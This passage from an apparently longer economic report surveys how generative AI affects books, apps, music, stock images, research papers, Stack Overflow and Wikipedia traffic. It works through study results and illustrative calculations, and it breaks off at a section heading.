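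In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas brought less creative writers level with the others in eight-sentence stories. AI has clearly not done that for whole books. But the comparison within authors leaves out anyone who has published only with AI. Some of these people would never have written a book without it, so even a book with few readers may be more than they would otherwise have published.

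### How readers can gain when the average book gets worse

Readers choose which books to read, so they may gain from a larger supply even if most of it is poor. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the study, Seth and Andrey compare easily made books to "shots on goal".

Suppose book quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At first there are 1,000 new books with a mean quality of 0. AI then raises the number to 3,000 and lowers the mean to −0.5.

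| Position | Quality with 1,000 books | Quality with 3,000 books | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.21 | −0.11 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.33 | +0.05 |
| 500th best | 0.00 | 0.47 | +0.47 |

The 500th-best book used to be average but is now in the top sixth of a larger group, so it is better than before even though the average book is worse. The 10th-best book gets slightly worse, because the extra attempts don't make up for the lower average so near the top. The two effects cancel out at around the 60th-best book. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern, with no gain at the top and larger gains further down.

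To put a value on the whole selection, economists estimate consumer surplus, which is what buyers get from a good beyond what they pay for it. In a standard model called the logit, surplus is proportional to

log(1 + the sum of exp(*q*) over all books),

where *q* is a book's quality and the 1 stands for the option of not choosing a book. A book of quality 2 adds 7.4 to the sum, one of quality 0 adds 1 and one of quality −2 adds only 0.14. Good books therefore count for much more than bad ones, but even a terrible book adds a little.

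In the example, tripling the number of books multiplies the expected sum by 3, and the fall in mean quality multiplies it by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, so the sum rises by about 82%. Surplus rises by less because it depends on the logarithm of the sum. The sum goes from about 1,649 to 3,000, but its logarithm goes from 7.4 to 8.0, a gain of 8%. If people found most books much less attractive than doing something else, the sum would be small and the gain in surplus could approach 82%.

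Reimers and Waldfogel use a version of the model in which books compete more with each other than with other ways to spend an evening. A new thriller then mostly takes readers from other thrillers, so variety is worth less. With the strength of competition they chose, tripling the number of books in the example would multiply the key term by 1.84 instead of 3. With the fall in quality included, that term would rise by 12% instead of 82%.

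In the real market, AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by an estimated 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, a small gain for readers given the very large increase in titles. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how closely books are assumed to compete.

The January version estimated the gain at a quarter to a half. It used a different comparison, between a world in which all books came from the 2020–2022 process and one in which all came from the 2023–2025 process. This difference explains some of the change in the estimate but not all of it, because NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) also compares those two periods and reports much smaller gains.

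| Scenario | January version | NBER summary |
|---|---|---|
| As many books as before, at the lower quality | −13% | −13% |
| The actual number of books, 2023–2025 | +21% | about +5% |
| Three times as many books as before | +53% | about +10% |

The estimate changed so much between versions that it is best treated as a sign of a small gain, rather than a measurement of its size.

The revised method also could not have found a loss, because it compares each year's full list of books with the same list minus the AI books, and in its formula extra books never reduce surplus. The useful finding is how small the gain was.

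### The cost of finding a good book

In the formula, readers can compare every book without any effort, so extra books never do harm. Suppose instead that a reader looks at five random titles from a list of 100, of which she would enjoy ten. She has a 42% chance of seeing at least one she would enjoy. If AI adds 200 titles and she would enjoy four of them, the number of books she would enjoy rises from 10 to 14, but her chance of seeing one falls to 21%.

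Goldberg and Lam (2025) model this problem as a market in which buyers have to search for what they want, and AI products can cause congestion and crowd out other products.

Readers follow authors they know and use rankings and reviews rather than picking titles at random. Rankings and reviews make most unpopular books hard to find. AI books get lower star ratings on average, so the ratings are somewhat informative.

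A high average rating can hide complaints that AI wrote a book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4% of the reviews made this complaint, rising to 35% for books about generative AI. One book averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews said AI had written it. Some of these reviewers were using "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing, and the sample deliberately excludes satisfied readers. But buyers have little other information, because Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers.

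Crowded listings may hurt authors more than readers. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may no longer appear among related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms.

### More books competing for each sale

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of how AI books affect other authors. It uses a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers left out books that had hardly sold and ran Pangram on the full text of the rest.

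| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books whose text is more than a quarter AI-generated make up a smaller share of sales than of titles. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026. Some sell very well, and the most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut.

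Most authors who used AI did not publish faster afterward. Of 824 author names that had published a book with more than a quarter AI-generated text, 311 released more books a month over the following year than they had before. Some authors use several pen names, so the number who sped up may be higher.

The study's main finding is that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution.

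Much of that fall could have happened without AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every title in the first quarter is new, while later quarters include a growing number of older ones. If authors released 100 books every quarter, and each earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every quarter after that, then by the 13th quarter the number of selling titles would have grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold. Revenue per title would have fallen from $100 to about $26 without any change in the market.

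A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only what each book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text it fell in seven of eight, so the decline can't be entirely due to poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

AI may still not be the cause. Revenue per title rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and fell only afterwards. The data begin in 2023, so they can't show whether earnings were already declining before ChatGPT. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors have published more since 2024, so human authors also face more competition from each other.

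Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the one exception, fantasy and horror, as evidence against a general decline. AI text appeared latest and was least common in that genre, where revenue per title for books without AI text rose by 35%. This fits their explanation, but a single genre could also have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

They also found that books without AI text lose more of their lead in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow unlimited books for about $12 a month. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a cheaply made book can compete more easily there. The genres also differ in other ways, and the researchers don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

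Detector errors could especially affect the result for human authors. A book counts as having no AI text only if Pangram flags none of its passages. If Pangram checked each novel in 200 passages and wrongly flagged 0.04% of human-written passages, its error rate in a test on other texts, about 8% of entirely human novels would be put in the "up to a quarter" group and hardly any in the group above that. Missed AI text matters more, because if authors have become better at disguising it, some AI books that sell poorly will be in the "no AI" group and lower its average.

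### A gain for readers and a loss for authors

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate what readers gain from a wider choice, while Chakrabarty and colleagues study what happens to other authors. Their interest comes partly from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about training AI on books. The judge suggested that flooding a market with substitutes could count against an AI company, but the authors who sued offered no evidence that this was happening.

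Both findings can be true at once. In a hypothetical market, 100 authors have one book each and earn $10,000 in total, or $100 per book. AI adds 200 titles, and readers now spend $10,500, of which $1,500 goes to the AI books. The 100 authors now earn $9,000, or $90 each, which is 10% less than before, while revenue per title across the whole market has fallen by 65%, to $35. The readers who switched could still have bought the old books, so they presumably preferred the new ones or their lower prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit, and call the overall effect on welfare unclear.

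A purchase is weaker evidence that a book benefited its buyer when the buyer didn't know that AI wrote it. It would still count as a sale if she gave up after a chapter and would have avoided the book had she known.

The studies seem to disagree on one point. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, books without AI text attract about as many ratings as before ChatGPT, while in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data such books earn less than in 2023. This may be because the first study covers every kind of e-book and the second only self-published genre fiction, where readers can easily swap one book for another. The studies also use different measures. Reimers and Waldfogel's average reflects the typical book, whereas average revenue depends heavily on a few bestsellers, so it can fall when the top sellers earn less.

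Lower earnings could eventually hurt readers too, if they led good authors to stop writing. So far, authors who started before ChatGPT are publishing more than they used to. Some may be using AI to write faster, although the detector finds AI text in only about a tenth of returning authors' books. Others may be publishing more because each book now earns them less.

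## Apps, music, images and research papers: output against use

The number of new e-books tripled, but readers benefited only a little. Some other markets also have figures on how much more people make, how much of it others use, and what happens to work made without AI. Apps test the hopeful view especially well, because building one used to take skills that few people had.

### The missing apps arrive

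In 2025, sceptics of AI coding argued that if AI made programmers so much faster, far more new software should have been appearing in the app stores, and it wasn't. The number of new iPhone apps had indeed stayed roughly level for the three years before 2025, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, although ChatGPT and AI coding assistants were available for most of that time.

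The estimates below come from Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm. The first two rows are from TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, and the last two are from Sellers (2026), *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*.

| Period | New apps in Apple's App Store | Downloads of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, the previous record | 890,000 | |
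| 2022, the low point | about 420,000 | |
| 2025 | about 600,000 (up 30%) | 35.4 billion (up 3%) |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 (double the year before) | 17.6 billion (up 2%) |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 1.1 million new apps, a quarter more than in 2016. Other counts also show growth, though it is slower. The Decoder reports increases of 24% for 2025 as a whole and 60% for that December. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (MacStories, 2026) reports that Appfigures, a rival data firm, found a 60% rise in the first quarter of 2026.

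The sceptics were right about the early tools, but coding agents have made their argument outdated. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that only suggest code as a person types raised the number of software releases by about 10%, too little to stand out in an app store's totals. Agents that work alongside the developer added another 20%. GitHub launched the first widely used one in February 2025.

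These are gains for people who already wrote software, so they can't explain a doubling of new apps, though an influx of newcomers could. TechSpot reports that people with little or no coding experience are the main force behind the surge, but the only figure it gives is "tens of thousands" of apps made with tools such as Replit and Bolt.new, which build an app from a description. Even 90,000 would be less than a fifth of the apps released in the first half of 2026. Some newcomers will have used other tools, and professionals with agents may each be releasing more apps.

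Demirer and colleagues also counted new releases in other stores. The last column shows how the share of new apps with almost no users changed during 2025. An app has almost no users if, within three months, it gets fewer than ten ratings on Apple's store, fewer than 100 downloads on Google's or fewer than ten downloads on Chrome's.

| Store | New releases a month, earlier | New releases a month, 2026 | Share with almost no users |
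|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April) | 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (middle of the year) | a smaller rise |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (middle of the year) | 18% to 31% |

Google's store received more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020, so its recent growth reverses only part of a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, shows no acceleration.

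### Why downloads stayed flat

One explanation is that most of the new apps aren't worth much. On this view, the number of releases is a poor measure of value compared with what people use or pay for. Another explanation is that demand is saturated, because people have limited time for their phones and already have apps to fill it.

Saturation could explain why total downloads barely grew, but not why new apps failed to take downloads from old ones. If a much better budgeting app came out, people would switch to it, and downloads of new apps would rise even if nobody spent more time on their phone. Demirer and colleagues looked for this by adding up the use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. New iPhone apps received about as many ratings in 2025 as in 2024, and new Android apps about as many downloads. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, as they had before agents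 arrived.

Either the extra apps were no better than what people already had, or people never found the good ones, as can happen with books. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which is true.

They reject the possibility that people are switching to niche apps that suit them better, because a growing share of new apps have almost no users. But the number of apps that find an audience can rise while their share falls. On Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps still rose if releases grew by more than half. For Chrome extensions, growth of about a fifth would have been enough. Releases in both stores have probably grown by more than these amounts since the start of 2025, so somewhat more apps may now reach a small audience. Because total use was flat, any use these apps gained was lost by other new apps.

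Downloads and ratings are also weak measures of value. An app that someone opens every morning and one that she deletes after a minute each count as one download. Three months may be too short for a good app to spread, and the newest apps in the data date from early 2026. These figures make it unlikely that the first wave of AI-built apps greatly benefited the public, but they provide little evidence for or against a small benefit.

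### Programs that never reach a store

Many people may now build programs for themselves and never publish them. These programs wouldn't appear in app stores, and if people used them instead of paid apps, downloads would fall as people created more.

According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a customer should build a tool if the cost of writing, checking, running and maintaining it, plus the expected cost of its failures, is lower than the cost of buying one. Suppose a small firm pays $300 a month for booking software, or $7,200 over two years. An employee could build a replacement with an agent for $2,000 and keep it running for $1,000 a year, for a two-year total of $4,000. A 10% chance of a fault that costs the firm $20,000 would raise the expected total to $6,000, and building would still be cheaper. A 20% chance would raise it to $8,000, and the firm should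 keep its subscription. AI clearly lowers the cost of writing the tool, but it is less certain that it lowers the costs of checking, running and maintaining it, or the expected cost of its failures.

The best evidence that organisations build software with AI instead of buying it is a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite. Of 1,719 respondents from organisations in 97 countries, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The answers don't show how much spending this replaced, and nobody checked whether the tools worked.

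Spending doesn't yet show a shift from buying software to building it. Purchased software gained a larger share of American business investment, and installations of the commercial programs that Malo and colleagues tracked kept growing. Both could happen even if firms are also building small tools themselves.

There is even less evidence about individuals. Demirer and colleagues show that the number of new public code projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, has risen well above its earlier trend since early 2025. Many of these projects probably serve only their owners. Codex is also spreading fastest among people who don't write software for a living. Neither fact shows how many people have built a program they regularly use, though a survey could easily measure this. Until one does, private software remains a plausible reason to think app stores understate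 what people create.

### Music: about half of uploads and very little listening

The French streaming service Deezer has used software since the start of 2025 to detect tracks made entirely by AI. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the service was receiving nearly 90,000 of these a day, more than half of all new tracks on the busiest days. These AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

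Deezer's earlier announcements also show what has happened to non-AI music. The sources for the first three columns, from top to bottom, are WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property; Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025); Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*; and giacomo.mov's *AI Music Now Half of All Streaming Uploads* (2026). The last column is the total number of tracks, calculated by dividing the number of AI tracks by their share, minus the AI tracks.

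| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

Musicians seem to be uploading about as much as before, in addition to the AI tracks. The number of e-books without AI text also stayed about the same. But "all other tracks" includes songs made partly with AI. SubmitHub, a music promotion service, ran its own detector on more than a million releases from July 2026 and found that 23.2% were fully AI-generated and another 15.3% partly, according to *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals* (Ross, 2026). By that count, about a fifth of the music that isn't fully AI-generated contains some AI audio, so the amount made without any AI audio may have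 fallen.

Deezer judged that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the whole service. Typically, someone uploads tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. If 85% of the plays are fake, people's listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects when it calculates royalties, but streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so undetected fraud takes money from other musicians.

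The share of plays that are fraudulent can't support Deezer's conclusion that fraud is the main purpose of uploading these tracks. If bots played two out of 100 AI tracks a total of 8,500 times, and people played the other 98 a total of 1,500 times, 85% of plays would be fraudulent, but only 2% of the tracks would be involved in fraud. The other 98 could be by people who enjoyed making a song and hoped a few friends would listen. Some tracks have no listeners at all, and in July Deezer said it would start deleting AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, along with those involved in fraud, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports.

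Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, which also reduces listening. But the result is similar at Apple Music, where an executive quoted by giacomo.mov said fully AI tracks made up more than a third of tracks delivered to the service and less than 0.5% of listening.

Another Deezer figure seems to conflict with this. According to Deezer (2026), 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey for the company, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures cover different groups, but many listeners probably don't know what is in their playlists.

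The 57% is compatible with people listening to very little AI-generated music. If 0.3% of saved tracks are AI-generated, and each person picks 300 tracks independently, 59% of people will have at least one AI-generated track. Most of them will have only one or two.

People may not be able to tell AI music from human music. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, although three songs are too few to say much about AI music in general. But the share of streaming users who would listen to a fully AI track at least once fell from 66% to 61% in a year. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a separate survey by Luminate, an entertainment data company, in which interest in AI music also fell between May and November as some people's views turned from positive to negative.

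### Images: more sales and fewer human sellers

Stock images, which businesses and journalists license to illustrate their work, are the main exception so far. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest sites that sell them. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images on some subjects, but not on those where a picture might include a brand name and cause legal trouble. This gave the researchers a comparison group, which the studies of apps and music lack.

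They used a method called difference-in-differences. If *A* is the result for subjects that allowed AI images and *B* the result for subjects that did not, the estimated effect is

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before).

For example, if the number of new images rose from 100 to 190 where the site allowed AI and from 100 to 112 where it did not, the effect of allowing AI would be 90 − 12, or 78. Subtracting the 12 removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole site, such as a busy year for advertising.

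| Monthly outcome | Estimated effect of allowing AI images |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% |
| Sellers who don't use AI | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Variety of images | +28% to +35% |

Buyers wanted many of the new images, so total sales rose, but only half as much as the number of new images, and each image was less likely to sell. Sales of images made without AI fell substantially. Goldberg and Lam's estimates imply that about 800 fewer such images appeared each month, roughly 13% of what sellers had produced before. The sellers who left seem to have been the weaker ones, since the quality of human-made images rose.

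The market changed most in subjects with few images, where production shifted almost entirely to AI and sales grew faster than elsewhere. A blogger who needs a picture of a rare orchid now has more choice, but a photographer who specialised in rare orchids may have lost her customers. The shift to AI was smaller for pictures of people. Sellers must have a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is hard to provide for an AI-generated face.

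The same artists and buyers could be active both in subjects that allowed AI and in subjects that didn't, which weakens the comparison. If photographers moved from the first group to the second, the number of human sellers would fall in one and rise in the other, and the method would count the move twice. An extra sale may also be worth less than it seems, because buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images and pay nothing more to use a leftover download.

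This market differs from the App Store and Deezer in ways that probably helped. Staff review every image for quality and originality before it goes on sale, and sellers must label AI images. Buyers are professionals who prefer a picture that hasn't appeared elsewhere, so they have a reason to look for new ones, unlike someone who already has a favourite weather app.

### Research papers: more output and a less reliable sign of quality

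Scientists wrote papers before they had AI, and their careers depend on publishing. What they do can therefore show what happens when writing gets easier for people who already have a lot to write, but not whether access to AI turns other people into creators.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal has accepted them. To detect AI use, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions. They looked for later abstracts whose word use resembled the model's, and counted an author as an AI user from the first such paper onward.

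| Field of the preprint archive | Rise in papers after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Mainly physics, mathematics and computing | 36% |
| Biology | 53% |
| Social sciences, law and humanities | 60% |

These increases are relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. The gain was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%. This difference is consistent with AI mainly saving people the work of writing in a foreign language. Weaker writers also gained more in the workplace trials.

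Some of the measured gain may come from the method. An author can only become an "AI user" by posting a paper, so the date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. Prolific authors are also more likely to be counted as AI users by mistake, because each paper is another chance for a false flag. Kusumegi and colleagues got similar results with other detection methods and thresholds, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

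The researchers had no direct measure of how much people read or used the extra papers. They checked whether a journal or conference had accepted each preprint by June 2024, and how acceptance related to the complexity of the writing, judged by sentence and word length. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be accepted if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

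Sophisticated prose used to be a rough sign that an author had taken care and knew the subject. Chatbots can now produce it for anyone, so editors lose a quick way to sort a growing number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the newcomers AI has helped most.

The data end in June 2024, and the researchers expect later models to have much larger effects. Those models can also help with the research itself, so a study of today's papers might find a different link between AI use and quality.

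### Where extra output found users

| Market | How much more people make | How much of it others use | Work made without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | New apps doubled in a year | Downloads up 2% | Unknown, since the counts don't separate it |
| Music on Deezer | Fully AI tracks up more than fourfold since April 2025 | 1–3% of streams, mostly fraudulent | Roughly steady, though some now contains AI audio |
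| Stock images | New images up 78% | Sales up 39% | About 13% fewer new images |
| Research papers | AI users post 36–60% more | Not measured directly | Not measured |

Output rose far more than use in every market with figures for both, as it did for books. People's attention doesn't grow when things become easier to make, so this pattern would appear even if the new work were as good as the old. That makes it weak evidence that AI work is bad, though it is good evidence that counting releases exaggerates what the public has gained.

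AI work found the most buyers in the one market that screened and labelled it, which is also where human sellers clearly lost ground. On Deezer, where people hardly listen to AI tracks, other musicians upload as much as ever. AI work that people want threatens human creators more than a large amount of AI work that people ignore, unless the ignored work makes theirs harder to find or fraud takes their royalties.

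## What people stop doing when they have a chatbot

AI songs on Deezer mostly added to the music people were already making. But chatbots also replace things people used to do, such as searching the web, asking strangers for help or paying a copywriter.

Some of this substitution does no harm. A cook who asks ChatGPT how many grams are in a cup of flour gets the answer she would have found on a recipe site, only sooner. But the Turkish pupils who copied answers lost practice, a programmer who no longer asks her question in public leaves no reply for others to find, and a copywriter whose clients switch to AI loses income.

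Many older services were already declining before November 2022, so a fall in use after that date doesn't show that chatbots caused it. Researchers therefore compare the change in a service's use with the change at a similar service that chatbots affected less. Goldberg and Lam used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study stock images. It works only if use of the two services would have changed at the same rate without chatbots.

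### Programmers stop asking each other

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions and anyone can read the replies. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the total number of questions and answers posted each week fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four others between January 2022 and May 2023 to estimate how much of this fall was due to ChatGPT.

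| Comparison site | Subject | Why ChatGPT should have affected it less |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow in Russian | Programming | ChatGPT is officially unavailable in Russia |
| Segmentfault, in Chinese | Programming | ChatGPT is officially unavailable in mainland China |
| Mathematics | University maths | The free ChatGPT of the time was poor at maths |
| MathOverflow | Research maths | The same |

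Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow was 15% lower on average over the six months, and about 25% lower by the end. The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound, since some people in Russia and China get round the restrictions and ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the maths sites slightly too. They cite a similar estimate, a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks, from *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Burtch and others.

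The number of posts about widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, tended to fall more than the number about niche ones. ChatGPT had more code to learn from in the popular languages, so this pattern fits the idea that programmers switched to it where it worked best. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce the same pattern.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was not just replacing poor or beginner-level posts on the site. They found no clear change in how users voted on posts. Posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, while posts by people who had posted between one and 100 times before fell by about 22%.

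Neither result shows how hard the questions people stopped posting were. A clear question about a common error can get many votes even if it is easy. Experienced users also cut back more on answers than on questions, which is expected when there are fewer questions to answer.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's research magazine, describes a more direct test by Sharma and Li, who used the topic labels on 9.3 million questions to separate familiar topics from new combinations. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Most of the early loss was therefore in questions on familiar topics, where an older answer may often have existed, although such questions can still be hard.

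Since then the site has lost nearly everything. PPC Land gives the number of new questions from Stack Overflow's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2.18 million |
| 2022 | 1.34 million |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

People asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. Sharma and Li's percentages imply that questions with new combinations of topics alone once numbered about 43,000 a month, so most of the unusual questions must have disappeared too.

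The decline began well before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. At that rate, people would have asked about a million questions in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number. Chatbots probably explain most of that gap, but a question-and-answer site can also keep losing users on its own, because people who get slower replies have less reason to return.

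Switching from Stack Overflow to a chatbot often helps the person asking the question. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of a sample of new users' posts on Stack Overflow were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation. A chatbot replies in seconds. Programmers can also still read the site's roughly 24 million existing questions, though the monthly counts don't show how many do.

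### Searches that end on the results page

Google now puts an AI summary, which it calls an AI Overview, above the links for many searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures as a 2025 Pew Research Center study. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time.

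These records can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google may show summaries mainly for questions with short answers, which would lead to fewer clicks even without a summary.

An experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids this problem. Over 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026, and for two weeks it removed the summaries for a randomly chosen part of the group. The researchers report in ProMarket that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. The drop in the browsing records was 47% (from 15% to 8%), so the summaries probably caused much of it.

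Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that in the experiment, summaries made no measurable difference to time on site or to how often people went back to searching. Google argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. If summaries mainly saved people from opening a page to check one fact, the remaining visits should have been longer, so the summaries seem to replace some proper reading as well as quick checks. According to PPC Land, people with summaries also did not rate their searches as measurably better, so the gain in convenience may be small.

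Wikipedia offers a good, larger test because the same article often exists in several languages. Google added AI summaries to standard search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. The table shows average monthly visits per article from search engines.

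| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and German ones kept 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, so Google's summaries are estimated to have reduced search visits to English articles by about 5.5%. A comparison with French articles gives a reduction of 4.8%. Using the English figures alone would overstate the effect about threefold, because most of the 15.7% fall in English also occurred in German.

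The effect on people who saw the summaries must have been greater, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only American readers had seen them, their visits from search would have fallen by 12% to 14%. That estimate is probably a little high, because Google extended the summaries to other countries during the year. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the researchers' measure of search visits.

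Wikipedia's overall decline is larger. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen about 8% from a year earlier and attributed the drop to AI, according to the Pew Research Center. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation calls the loss of visitors from Google "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation). One target is to keep the fall in page views from Google under 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

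Chatbots can't explain all of Wikipedia's lost traffic. In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) compared views of 5,000 important articles in eight languages in 2016–2019 with views in the year to March 2026. Views fell by 26% overall. They fell by between 43% and 85% for mathematics, physical sciences and technology, but by under 10% for biographies and geography in half the languages. Pupils may have moved their science homework to chatbots. But English articles lost the least, even though English speakers took up chatbots in large numbers. Villa also blames social media, apps and changes in Google's rankings.

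AI answers don't always take readers away from other people's work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after Google introduced its AI summaries, which often link to Reddit. The Washington Post tested AI answers in its own site search with 37,561 readers, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. But the newspaper's answers linked only to its own articles, so it had much less to lose than a site that depends on Google.

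### When nobody writes the public answer

Chatbots learned much of what they can do from public websites, including Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. In the long run, people who get their answers from a chatbot may stop adding to those sites. Thousands of programmers could read a solution posted on Stack Overflow and point out mistakes in it, but an exchange with ChatGPT stays between the user and OpenAI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fear that the move to chatbots will leave less public data for training new models and give an advantage to companies that already have many users' conversations.

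Stack Overflow is the clearest evidence that contributions can collapse. *Coding Alone* (2026) finds a milder change on GitHub. Individual programmers produced more, but their participation in public reviews and comments no longer kept pace with their output as it once had. Contact with new people and other projects declined less. The study measured only public activity, so it can't show that the missing conversations moved to a chatbot.

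The evidence on Wikipedia is mixed. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, but edits rose by 37%, according to an article in The Signpost. A smaller group is doing more of the work, and the trend began years before ChatGPT. The article's author calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Lyu and others, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more views after its release than other articles did. They found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

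A drop in readers may not cause a proportional drop in editors. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors. If 8% of readers left and editors came from all readers equally, Wikipedia would eventually lose about 22,000 editors. But someone who only wanted to look up the height of Mont Blanc was never likely to become an editor, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

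The feared harm to AI itself has not appeared so far. Chatbots have become far better at programming since 2023, even though people have almost stopped posting new questions on Stack Overflow. AI companies can instead learn from users' conversations, pay people to write examples, or test whether a program runs. People who don't use those companies' products benefit less from this than they did from public answers. The harm may still appear later, when a new programming tool comes out and few people discuss its faults publicly.

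### Hired help

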